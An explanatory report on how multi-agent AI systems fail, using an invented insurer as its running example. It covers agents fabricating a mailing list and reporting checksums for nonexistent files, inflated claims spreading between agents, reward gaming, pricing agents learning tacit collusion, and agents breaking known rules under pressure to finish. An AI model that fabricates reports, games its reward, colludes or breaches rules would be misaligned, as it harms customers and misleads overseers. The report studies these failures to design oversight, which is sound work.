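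In the two pipelines that GPT-4o started in Barrak's experiment, 40% of its first answers to exam questions were wrong. When GPT-4o also filled the other two roles, 23% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 9% when Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it. Later agents can evidently correct many errors, and different models corrected more than further copies of GPT-4o did. But Gemini is also the strongest of the three models and got under 8% wrong on its own, so the mixed chain was no better than its best member. Critics also turned right answers into wrong ones in 0.25% to 1.9% of cases, depending on the model.

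A reviewer helps only if it checks the right thing. Cemri and colleagues describe a system that wrote a chess program and approved it because the code compiled, even though it did not follow the rules of chess. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence.

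The remedy is to have the reviewer go back to the original documents. Before the binding agent accepts the bakery, a reviewer could reread the surveyor's letter for the facts that decide the case, such as construction, roof year and trade, without seeing the intake agent's values. A program then compares the two sets of values. This requires reading every file twice, and it misses any error that both readers make.

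### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Researchers have partly measured how often a second model repeats the first one's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

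The 60% applies only when the reviewer is wrong too, so it is not the chance that a reviewer misses an error. Suppose the intake agent misreads 100 forms and the reviewer, reading the same forms afresh, misreads 30 of them. At 60% agreement, both would give the same wrong value on 18 forms, so 18 of the 100 errors would pass unseen. On the other 12, their wrong values would differ, and the disagreement would still alert someone. The insurer needs to know both how often the reviewer misreads forms that the intake agent has misread and how often their wrong values match. Kim and colleagues supply only the second figure, and theirs comes from multiple-choice tests, where there are few ways to be wrong.

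Using a reviewer model from another supplier only partly reduces shared errors. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others, with the judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it matched their own.

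*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors. Weaker models may also have contributed, since every model's vote counted equally.

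Anthropic met this problem in *Project Vend* (2025), in which one of its Claude models, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money by granting discounts and giving goods away. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. However, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which lost the shop the whole price.

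When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither Claudius nor its supervising agent, Cash, objected. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic noted that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as expected given that both ran on the same underlying model. The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic suspected that this may have happened despite Cash's supervision.

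Anthropic had more success with a simpler measure, instructing Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Quoted prices and waiting times rose and became more realistic. Anthropic changed models, tools and instructions during the same phase, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Still, the difference makes sense, because a price found on a supplier's website is new information, which a second opinion from the same model mostly is not.

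A very high approval rate is a warning sign, although it could also mean that the work is good. The insurer can check by slipping files with known errors into the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend measuring each pair of model and judge against known answers. The planted files test only for the kinds of error that staff thought to include.

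### Agreement that comes from conformity

Agents can also agree because they have seen each other's answers. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted a psychology experiment by Solomon Asch in which people gave plainly wrong answers after hearing others do so. A language model answered multiple-choice questions after six other agents, whose answers the researchers had scripted. The researchers counted how many questions the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after seeing the other agents' answers.

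| What the other agents did | Right answers lost, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Gave the same wrong answer | 23.5% |
| Gave right answers in earlier rounds, then a wrong one | 31.3% |
| Gave wrong answers in earlier rounds, then the right one | 47.2% |

The last row shows a different failure from the other two. The model rejected the group's correct answer, which it would have given by itself, apparently because the group had been wrong before. In the insurer's system, other agents might ignore a justified alarm from an agent that had already raised several false ones about flood zones.

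The size of the majority mattered. Llama3-70B's loss in the last row fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when only three of the six agents gave the group's answer. A single dissenter often weakened the effect too, but it made Qwen2-72B more likely to follow a wrong majority. Asking the model to double-check its answer also had mixed results. When previously reliable agents gave a wrong answer, the request cut Llama3-70B's losses from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%. Asking a model to double-check is therefore not a dependable remedy, and an insurer would have to test it on the model it uses.

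These models date from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones tended to be more independent, so current models may conform less, but the problem remains. In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared.

Conformity is visible in the trace if the software saves each agent's answer before discussion. The agents start with different answers and then converge, although none of them has introduced a new fact. If the insurer had three agents judge a photograph of a doubtful roof, it could have each commit to a verdict before seeing the others' and refer the case to an underwriter whenever the verdicts differ. This removes the pressure to conform but not the errors that the models share from the start, so three verdicts of "sound roof" are weaker evidence than three fully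 independent verdicts would be.

### Inventions that become shared facts

AI Digest runs the AI Village, where several agents each have a computer, share a group chat and work towards a common goal while the public watches. In 2025, four of them set out to hold an event for 100 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's model o3 referred to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with a fitting name.

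All four agents then searched for the list for four days. AI Digest's timeline records that o3 even reported checksums (digital fingerprints) for files that weren't there. Viewers repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents had written it into their memories and kept returning to it. Claude Opus 4 finally tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the help desk. The agents ran for two hours a day, and AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* puts the loss at eight hours.

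AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a later episode in which a claim grew as agents repeated it. Several Claude agents emailed charities about a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and one of them, Heifer International, declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. After dozens of emails, Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1's memory contained both the rejection and the claim that Heifer had validated the tool.

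Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* compares the AI Village to a field site. It is not a controlled experiment, and its cases don't show how often errors spread between agents, but they do show how. An agent states something false, another stores it without recording the source, and each later repetition looks like confirmation. The insurer's intake agent could start the same process by making up a claim that a certain broker's buildings "have all passed inspection" and saving it as a note. If the risk and binding agents could read that note, they would soon be relying on it too.

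The warning sign is a fact that appears in several agents' memories but in no outside document. The insurer can require agents to record the origin of each stored fact, such as a page of the form or an inspector's report, and keep them from acting on facts without one. Agents can also check the origin of each other's claims. In *The Best Lack All Conviction*, another account from the AI Village, one agent reported that it could not find a comment that a second agent claimed to have answered, so the second checked whether its reply existed.

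But the check has to include reading the source. A program that only checked whether the mailing list existed would have accepted Sonnet's empty file because it had the right name. Once staff find a false claim, they also need to delete it from every agent's memory, since telling the agents in the chat was not enough to end the search.

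## How learning produces unwanted behaviour

Even without a malfunction, a learning agent can learn from its rewards and data to behave in ways the organisation did not want.

### Rewards that miss the aim

A learning agent learns to increase the number its designers chose as its reward. If that number is a stand-in for the real aim, the agent may raise it in ways that work against the aim. Researchers call this reward gaming or reward hacking. Trial and error favours any behaviour that scores well, so this can happen without any intention to cheat.

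If the insurer had rewarded its pricing agent for each contract won, the agent would soon have quoted the bakery $12,750, the lowest premium the guideline allows. This reward has the same flaw as a sales director's bonus, because it comes as soon as a low premium wins the contract, while the claims may come years later.

The insurer's actual reward, expected profit, is better but has a related weakness. Nobody knows a building's true cost when the agent quotes, so the agent relies on the risk agent's estimate. Suppose 100 bakeries apply, all identical on paper to the first one. Half have modern wiring and a true expected loss of $6,000 a year, and half have old wiring and a true expected loss of $12,000. The risk agent has no data on wiring and estimates $9,000 for all of them. Competitors inspect the wiring and quote the safer bakeries about $10,000 and the riskier ones about $20,000.

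| Premium | Safer bakeries won | Riskier bakeries won | Profit the agent measures | True expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0 | 30 | $90,000 | $0 |
| $13,800 | 5 | 50 | $99,000 | −$36,000 |

Expenses add $3,000 per contract, so a riskier bakery really costs the insurer $15,000 a year and a safer one $9,000. The agent's premium cut raised measured profit by $9,000 but lowered true profit by $36,000. Although every quote complies with the guideline, the insurer now wins mostly the customers it has underpriced, which economists call adverse selection.

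The insurer would eventually discover the mistake from claims, but slowly. If fires are the only losses and each costs $600,000, a riskier bakery has a 2% chance of a fire each year and a safer one 1%. There is then a 35% chance that none of the 55 bakeries won at $13,800 has a fire in the first year. If the risk agent's estimate were right, that chance would be 44%. A year without fires is therefore almost no evidence that the estimate is right.

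The insurer could add claims to the reward as they arrive, but a single fire would wipe out the measured profit on more than 300 contracts, so the agent would mostly be reacting to luck. The insurer can check faster by sending a surveyor to a sample of the buildings the agent has won. If nearly all of them have old wiring, the insurer learns of the problem before the first fire.

### Agents that change each other's conditions

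The underpriced bakeries also affect the risk agent. The insurer refits the risk agent's model each year on recent claims, and the pricing agent's quotes determine which buildings those claims come from. Of the 55 bakeries won at $13,800, 50 are riskier, so the average expected loss across the 55 is about $11,450. With enough claims, the refitted model would estimate roughly that figure for every bakery. The actuarial premium would rise from $15,000 to about $19,100, and the permitted range would move to $16,200 to $22,000.

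The pricing agent estimated its chances of winning at premiums between $12,750 and $17,250, so most of what it has learned is then useless. The safer bakeries can pay $10,000 elsewhere, so they stop buying from the insurer. The next refit uses data from only the riskier bakeries and puts the expected loss near $12,000. Both agents have worked properly, but the insurer now covers only badly wired bakeries, although nobody decided that it should.

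Q-learning, a simple and widely studied form of reinforcement learning, shows why this is a general difficulty. The agent keeps a table with a value Q for every action in every situation, and after each action it updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a the action taken and π the reward received. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for any action a′ in the next situation, s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest experience counts, and the discount factor δ, below 1, sets how much future rewards count.

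For a single agent in a stable environment, this procedure finds the best decision rule under certain conditions. When several agents learn at once, each agent's reward and next situation also depend on what the others do, and the others keep changing. The table then mixes recent experience with older experience from when the other agents behaved differently. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, note that nothing guarantees in advance that such agents will settle on stable behaviour.

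In their simulations of competing pricing agents, nearly all pairs settled, but only once the agents had almost stopped experimenting. With mid-range settings this took 850,000 rounds on average. The researchers then gave the settled agents new opponents. The original pairs had earned 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly could have made, but the new pairs earned only about 20% at first. Their profits recovered to somewhat below the original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The agents' learned behaviour was largely specific to one opponent, so testing an agent against its current opponents is a poor guide to how it will behave in its first weeks with new ones.

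Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents with individually sensible objectives can produce a poor result together, even when one organisation controls every agent.

The insurer can reduce the problem by letting only one agent change at a time. It could freeze the pricing agent's estimates while it refits the risk agent's model, test the new combination before release, and then let the pricing agent resume learning, starting with small steps. But the pricing agent cannot respond if competitors change their prices during the freeze.

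### Refusals that nobody can check

The insurer has no claims data on the safer bakeries that went elsewhere, or on any applicant it declines. Computer scientists use the term "selective labels problem" for cases like this, where an organisation's own decision determines whether it sees the outcome. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024), which cites 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues, lists insurance, health care and criminal justice among the fields affected.

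An insurer can learn from a wrong acceptance because it eventually leads to a claim, but a wrong refusal gives it no evidence of the mistake. Suppose two joinery workshops burn down soon after the insurer accepts them, and the binding agent, which receives the claims reports, stores a note that joineries are bad risks. It then declines every joinery. If the two fires were bad luck, the agent can't correct the note from later contracts because it no longer accepts any joineries.

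Loan records show how much outcome data can be missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications to the lending platform LendingClub from 2012. The platform issued 53,367 loans, about 14%, and 8,644 of those ended in default. Nobody knows how many of the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. LendingClub also made no loans below a credit score of 660, and 46% of applications fell below that line. An analyst can compare refused applicants above the line with accepted ones who had similar scores, but there are no repayment data for anyone below it.

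Lenders often use calculation to make up for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. They can train a model on accepted applicants as if these were everyone, or they can estimate the missing outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from the known ones, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as reject inference. These estimates can be badly wrong if the decision depended on something nobody recorded. For example, an underwriter who declined a workshop because of exposed cables in the yard may have written only "declined" in the file.

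*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreement between decision-makers. If a firm randomly assigns similar applications to two underwriters, and one accepts 70% while the other accepts 50%, the lenient underwriter's results provide evidence about cases the strict one would have refused. There is still no evidence about cases both would refuse. An insurer that replaces ten underwriters with one binding agent loses the evidence that their disagreement provided, probably without noticing.

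The most direct remedy is to accept a few declined applicants at random. Suppose the binding agent declines 2,000 applications a year on its own judgement, all with an actuarial premium of $15,000. The insurer accepts a random 5% of them, which gives 100 contracts, and each contract represents 20 declined applications in later analysis.

If every refusal was right and these buildings really cost $23,000 a year, the programme loses $8,000 per contract, or $800,000 a year. If half the refusals were wrong and those buildings cost only $12,000, the expected loss shrinks to $250,000:

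50 × $8,000 − 50 × $3,000 = $250,000.

In that case the insurer has also been turning away 1,000 profitable customers a year, worth $3 million, so the experiment pays for itself if its results help the insurer tell good applicants from bad.

A hundred contracts may be too few for that. Fires are rare, so the insurer might wait years for a clear answer, whereas a lender sees missed payments within months. Capping the insured value of these contracts would limit the loss from any one fire, but the insurer would then learn little about larger buildings. Employers have an easier version of the problem, because an unsuccessful interview costs far less than a burnt warehouse. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies a program that screens job applications partly to learn about candidates.

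The lottery must stay within the guideline. It can include joineries that the binding agent turned down on judgement, but not excluded trades or old roofs without an inspection. The hard limits therefore remain untested, like LendingClub's score limit of 660. People would have to change the guideline for a trial to find out whether 20 years is the right age for requiring a roof inspection.

Fairness also limits the use of random draws. Two owners with the same kind of building get different answers by chance, which may be hard to justify to the one who is declined. In lending, a draw can also harm the applicant it selects, because a borrower who cannot repay ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record. Rules on equal treatment and adequate premiums differ between places, so a firm should take legal advice before it starts and record every draw to show that it did not favour any group.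 Surveying some of the declined buildings avoids most of these problems. A survey would show whether a belief about wiring is false, but not how often such buildings burn.

### High prices without an agreement

Rival firms' pricing agents also learn from one another's behaviour, and this can harm customers instead of the insurer. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes algorithmic collusion as independent pricing programs learning to hold prices above the competitive level, and dates the idea to around 2015. This can happen without any manager proposing a cartel or the programs exchanging messages.

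Calvano and colleagues provided the best-known demonstration. Two simulated firms sold similar products, and a Q-learning agent for each one chose among 15 prices in every round. The agents remembered the previous round's prices but began without any knowledge of the market. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment and measured how far profits rose towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

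A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means the firms earn as much as a monopoly would. Across a wide range of learning settings, the gain lay between 70% and 90%. In the experiment the researchers studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To rule out poor learning as the cause of the high prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a single round. The other agent cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the first agent was worse off for having cut its price. When the agents had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a cut, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

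The main objection was speed, because if the insurer makes 12,000 quotes a year, 850,000 rounds would take about 70 years. A firm can train its agent in simulation first, but the experiment with new opponents suggests that much of what the agent learns there would not carry over.

Language models weaken this objection because they are already trained when they are deployed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. They tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each. Both sets told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or rivals' reactions. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not communicate. Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets. Instructions that only repeated the profit goal led to profits near the monopoly level, while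 instructions that mentioned undercutting led to lower prices.

Fish and colleagues also replaced the notes that an agent had written to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the markup a monopoly would charge, which is evidence that such reasoning helps keep prices high. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, they report that the main findings hold for the much newer GPT-5.2. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no, so a firm cannot find out whether its agent will collude by asking it.

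These experiments mostly used identical or very similar agents in simple markets. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when the agents differ, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. Their "patient" agents had instructions to value future profit.

| Competing agents | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
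| Two agents with unequal data on past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between agents reduced prices, but a difference in model size had little effect because the smaller model followed the larger one. Keppo and colleagues found that three agents took longer to coordinate than two, but then reached even higher prices. The experiments are simulations with one product per firm, and the researchers say that language models haven't been setting prices long enough to produce large-scale public data.

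Evidence from real markets concerns older pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did. This fits the idea that collusion requires the programs to respond to each other. Collusion can also occur without showing up in average prices. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), earlier research found that simulated firms run by language models divided up markets without communicating. Two insurers whose agents did the same might each leave certain trades to the other.

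The invented insurer's pricing agent is unlikely to collude in the strict sense. It is told only whether it won or lost a customer, so it cannot detect a rival's price cut and punish it. It could still overcharge by accident, since Calvano and colleagues note that programs that ignore competitors may underestimate how strongly customers react to price, but the guideline caps the bakery's premium at $17,250. The risk of collusion would grow if the insurer switched to a language-model agent and fed it rivals' quotes collected by brokers, so withholding those quotes is a sensible precaution. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department as saying "'The model did it' is not compliance", which suggests that ignorance of the agent's behaviour would be a poor defence.

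### Learning under a constraint

The main technical reply to unwanted learning is constrained reinforcement learning, in which designers set a limit on some kind of harm and the agent seeks the highest reward within it:

maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d.

J_r is the average reward a decision rule earns, J_c is the average cost it causes, and d is the highest average cost the designers accept. Cost here means whatever they want to limit, which need not be money. Suppose the insurer trains a new binding agent by reinforcement learning and counts a cost of 1 for each decision that breaches the guideline and 0 for any other. J_c is then the breach rate, and d = 0.02 permits a rate of up to 2%.

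A common training method turns the limit into a penalty. The agent maximises J_r − λ(J_c − d), where the multiplier λ (lambda) is the price of a breach. After each batch of decisions, the training program adjusts that price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)).

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old λ. The step size η (eta) controls how quickly λ changes, and the maximum keeps λ from falling below zero, which would reward the agent for breaches. With λ starting at $500, η at $10,000 and d at 0.02, three batches might go as follows.

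| Breach rate in the batch | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$300 | $800 |
| 3% | +$100 | $900 |
| 1% | −$100 | $800 |

A breach that brings in $850 is worth committing when λ is $800 but not when it is $900. The breach rate can therefore swing above and below the limit before it settles, and it may never settle.

Kurz applies the same mathematics to a whole insurer, which maximises its expected utility subject to limits on capital, risk and legal compliance. Each multiplier is a "shadow price", the amount the insurer would gain from loosening a limit slightly. This is useful for a capital limit because managers can see how much the insurer gives up by being cautious. It suits legal rules less well, since breaking a rule can still be worthwhile in the model if a case is profitable enough to outweigh a fixed penalty.

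The constraint also applies only on average. With d at 2%, an agent that commits 200 breaches in 10,000 decisions satisfies it, even if all 200 involve buildings in flood zones. If 250 of the applications are for such buildings, the agent could wrongly accept 80% of them and still meet the limit. Separate limits for flood zones, old roofs and excluded trades would prevent this concentration, but each would still apply only on average within its group. Kurz's model also limits value at risk, which concerns losses in unusually bad outcomes. This is closer to what an insurer fears, but it still restricts only probabilities and does not block any single contract.

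With d set to zero, every breach raises λ and nothing lowers it, so the agent should commit fewer and fewer breaches. However, the penalty comes only after a breach, so an agent that learns by trial and error may have to commit some before it avoids them. Training in a simulation keeps those early breaches away from real customers. After release, the agent may still meet cases that the simulation did not contain, and even an agent with no breaches in 10,000 simulated decisions may commit one on its next decision.

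A limit that held during training can also fail when conditions change. Suppose a new flood map raises the number of applications in flood zones from 250 to 500, and the agent still wrongly accepts 80% of them. Breaches rise to 400 in 10,000 decisions, a rate of 4%, although the agent's decision rule hasn't changed. If the insurer fixed λ at release, λ can't rise to bring the rate back down. If training continues, λ rises only after the insurer has accepted buildings it should have referred.

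A constraint also cannot correct a faulty measurement. In the example with the old wiring, the insurer could have required the pricing agent to sell no more than 1% of contracts below cost. Every bakery contract was profitable according to the risk agent's estimate, so the pricing agent would have met the limit while losing $36,000 a year.

Constrained learning therefore suits limits on averages, such as keeping referrals below 10% of applications or the average discount below 5%. The insurer can enforce the premium rule by giving the pricing agent only choices within the 15% range. The binding agent's hard limits need a check outside the agent that can block each forbidden acceptance before it takes effect.

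## Turning guidelines into checks on each action

A program can block an acceptance that a guideline forbids only after someone has turned the guideline into conditions the program can test. The OCC's advice to state an agent's boundaries in testable terms requires the same work. Most of that work is deciding what the guideline means, and the coding is usually short.

### From sentences to conditions

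No agent may break any of the insurer's five rules, but the rules call for different responses, and they leave some decisions open.

| Kind | Part of the guideline | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Limit that blocks | Roof over 20 years old without an inspection; premium outside the 15% range; excluded trade | Stops the acceptance |
| Referral condition | Insured value above $5 million; building in a flood zone | Passes the case to an underwriter |
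| Matter of judgement | Which premium to quote within the range; whether to decline an application that breaks no rule | Leaves the choice to an agent or a person |

In pseudocode, which is a program written in near-ordinary English, two of the rules might look like this.

```
RULE 1: Insured value
Owner:       head of property underwriting
In force:    from 1 January 2026
Applies to:  accepting a new contract
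Inputs:      building_value, contents_value, income_value

IF any input is missing or unconfirmed      THEN refer
total = building_value + contents_value + income_value
IF total > $5,000,000                       THEN refer
OTHERWISE                                   allow

Exception:   none for agents; a senior underwriter may accept in person
```

```
RULE 2: Old roofs
Owner:       head of property underwriting
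In force:    from 1 January 2026
Applies to:  accepting a new contract
Inputs:      roof_year, inspection_date, today

IF roof_year is missing or unconfirmed      THEN refer
oldest_age = time from 1 January of roof_year to today
IF oldest_age <= 20 years                   THEN allow
IF inspection_date is in the last 12 months THEN allow
OTHERWISE                                   block

Exception:   after a full replacement, use the year of the new roof
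```

The owner had to settle several points that the guideline leaves open. The guideline doesn't define "insured value". The prototype in *Governing the Edge* adds up the replacement cost of buildings, contents and business income at one location, and rule 1 does the same. The year a roof was built also doesn't give its exact age. In October 2026, a roof from 2006 is 20 years and nine months old if it was finished in January, but 19 years and ten months old if it was finished in December. Rule 2 uses the earlier date. The owner also chose the 12-month period for an inspection.

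The pseudocode also shows that the original guideline requires an inspection but not a good result. An underwriter would assume that the result must be good, but rule 2 as written would let an agent accept a roof that the inspector had condemned.

Suppose the owner closes the gap by adding a requirement that the inspector find the roof "well maintained", and the software stores the inspector's answer as yes or no.

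| Inspector's letter | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Slates renewed in 2019, gutters clear, no leaks | yes |
| Sound for now, but patched in four places; the owner has twice put off repairs | yes |

An underwriter who read the second letter might ask for repairs first or charge more, but neither the binding agent nor the pricing agent can tell the two roofs apart. The insurer could replace the yes-or-no answer with facts such as the number of open repairs, the date of the last leak and the inspector's estimate of the roof's remaining life. These would capture much of the difference, but not the remark about an owner who puts off repairs, which may be a better sign of risk than the patches. If no set of fields captures what the underwriters care about, the check should refer the case to an underwriter.

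A real guideline needs far more of this work. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* uses a synthetic 143-page guidebook written by a language model. It has 16 general requirements and six more for each of 127 types of business, 778 in total. One rule excludes restaurants that earn more than half their revenue from alcohol, unless the contract has an added clause on liquor liability. To apply this rule to a form that lists $260,000 of alcohol sales and $500,000 of total sales, a program has to calculate that alcohol makes up 52% of sales and then look for the added clause.

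### Rules in the prompt

The easiest place to put the rules is the prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives with each case. The insurer can paste in the whole guideline, including its vague phrases, without any programming. But the model has to find, interpret and apply the relevant rule afresh for each case.

The best-known test of this ability is τ-bench (tau-bench), which the software company Sierra launched in June 2024. An agent talks to a simulated customer, for instance of an airline or a shop, and changes database records under written rules. In many tasks the right response is to refuse, as *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out. Leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the tasks in the older domains on the first attempt.

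Some of those points may be easy to earn. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks, because an unchanged database counted as a correct refusal.

In March 2026 Sierra released a harder test, τ-Knowledge, in which the agent must find the rules in a large collection of company documents. The May figures come from ZenML, which keeps a database on the use of language models.

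| Model | Passed on the first attempt | Passed on all of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. When Sierra gave the agent the right documents in March, the best result was still about 40%. An agent also fails if it follows every rule but leaves the request unfinished, so not all of these failures are breaches. Newer models have probably raised the scores again.

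The last column shows that GPT-5.5 passed 20.6% of tasks four times in a row. If all tasks were equally hard, its 37.4% pass rate would put that figure at about 2%, so it must handle some tasks dependably and others hardly ever. An insurer should therefore test each type of case separately, because an average over all applications could hide one type that the agent nearly always gets wrong.

Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, built a test closer to the insurer's work. A model assists a simulated underwriter at a fictional insurer, using free-text guidelines and a database that contains several versions of similar tables. Thirteen models, mostly from 2025, answered between 30% and about 90% of 300 tasks correctly. Scores fell by up to 20% when the same model had to be right on repeated attempts. In 58% to 66% of tasks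 about which insurance product to recommend, two small OpenAI models named products that were not in the guidelines, apparently drawing on general knowledge of the industry.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often an agent breaks a rule it knows, which none of these tests shows. It tested 12 open models in 97 office scenarios. A user assigned a task and left, and the agent could complete it only by breaking a rule, for example by paying a claim on hold for a fraud review. In half the runs, the software also told the agent to see the task through and sent it back to work when it stopped early.

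| Where the rule stood | Runs with a violation | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents seldom broke a rule because they had overlooked it. When they were under pressure to finish, 98.3% of violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, and in 89% of a sample of violations the agent had written the rule down first. The share of runs with such violations under pressure also differed widely between models, at 1.0% for GLM 5.3 and 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

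These rates are weak evidence about everyday work because every scenario forced a choice between the rule and the task, and no approver was available. They still give the insurer reason to take some simple precautions. It can put its hard limits in the instruction itself instead of pointing to a manual, and it can define a referral as a finished task. It should also guard any emergency route in its software, since the most common violation in the sample was using an exception procedure after the normal route had failed.

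Agents may follow rules even less reliably in long conversations. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) claims that agents break prohibitions more often as a conversation goes on but mostly keep performing required actions. Qwen 3.5 397B's compliance with one prohibition fell from 60% at the fifth turn to 10% at the twenty-fifth, but the model followed the other four at least 90% of the time throughout. The decline therefore seems to depend heavily on the rule.

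Good results can also hide breaches. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) turns regulations into executable rules and applies them to agents' complete traces. Under pressure, high task success often came with a sharp drop in compliance. An insurer that counted only correct final decisions would miss that drop.

### Requirements that weaken between agents

When several agents share the work, one agent's prompt may contain a rule that the next agent never sees. Suppose the risk agent finds a bookbinder's workshop in a flood zone and notes "must refer". A summary then turns the note into "some flood exposure, an underwriter may wish to look at this". The binding agent still learns of the flood zone but is not told to stop.

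*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss in 1,296 synthetic office episodes. A reviewing agent saw all the rules and correctly found that an action lacked a necessary approval. The researchers varied how the handoff presented this finding to a final agent, which chose an action based on the handoff without seeing the full rules.

| Form of the handoff | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
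|---|---|---|
| Requirement passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Short summary that keeps the fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Requirement fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summary of a summary | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 damaged handoffs. Without repair, the final agent chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when they restored an explicit stop, the missing condition, the person able to resolve it and a permitted alternative. When they restored everything except the explicit stop, it was 7.0%. Telling the final agent to check authorisation also cut the rate, to 1.6%, but left the handoff misleading for any other agent that might read it.

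The experiment probably overstates the danger for a well-built system, because the researchers told the final agent to trust the handoff and not to let caveats alone stop it. An agent that could look up the original rule might do better. The lesson for the insurer is to send "must refer" as a field that no agent can reword.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the term "constraint drift" to describe how rules lose force as agents summarise, delegate and act. They propose storing each rule outside any agent's memory, as a data record with a version number, a scope and an expiry date. Software would then check every critical action against the current records.

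Li and colleagues tried a reduced version on 4,979 recorded traces in which agents handled private data. Filtering the final answer cut the share of traces with leaks in that answer from 27.2% to 2.9%, but 68.8% of traces still leaked data in messages between agents. Checking each message and each entry in shared memory reduced these leaks to 4.6%. The strictest setting they tried removed every forbidden item from the final answers, but it also removed all the information the agents were allowed to give.

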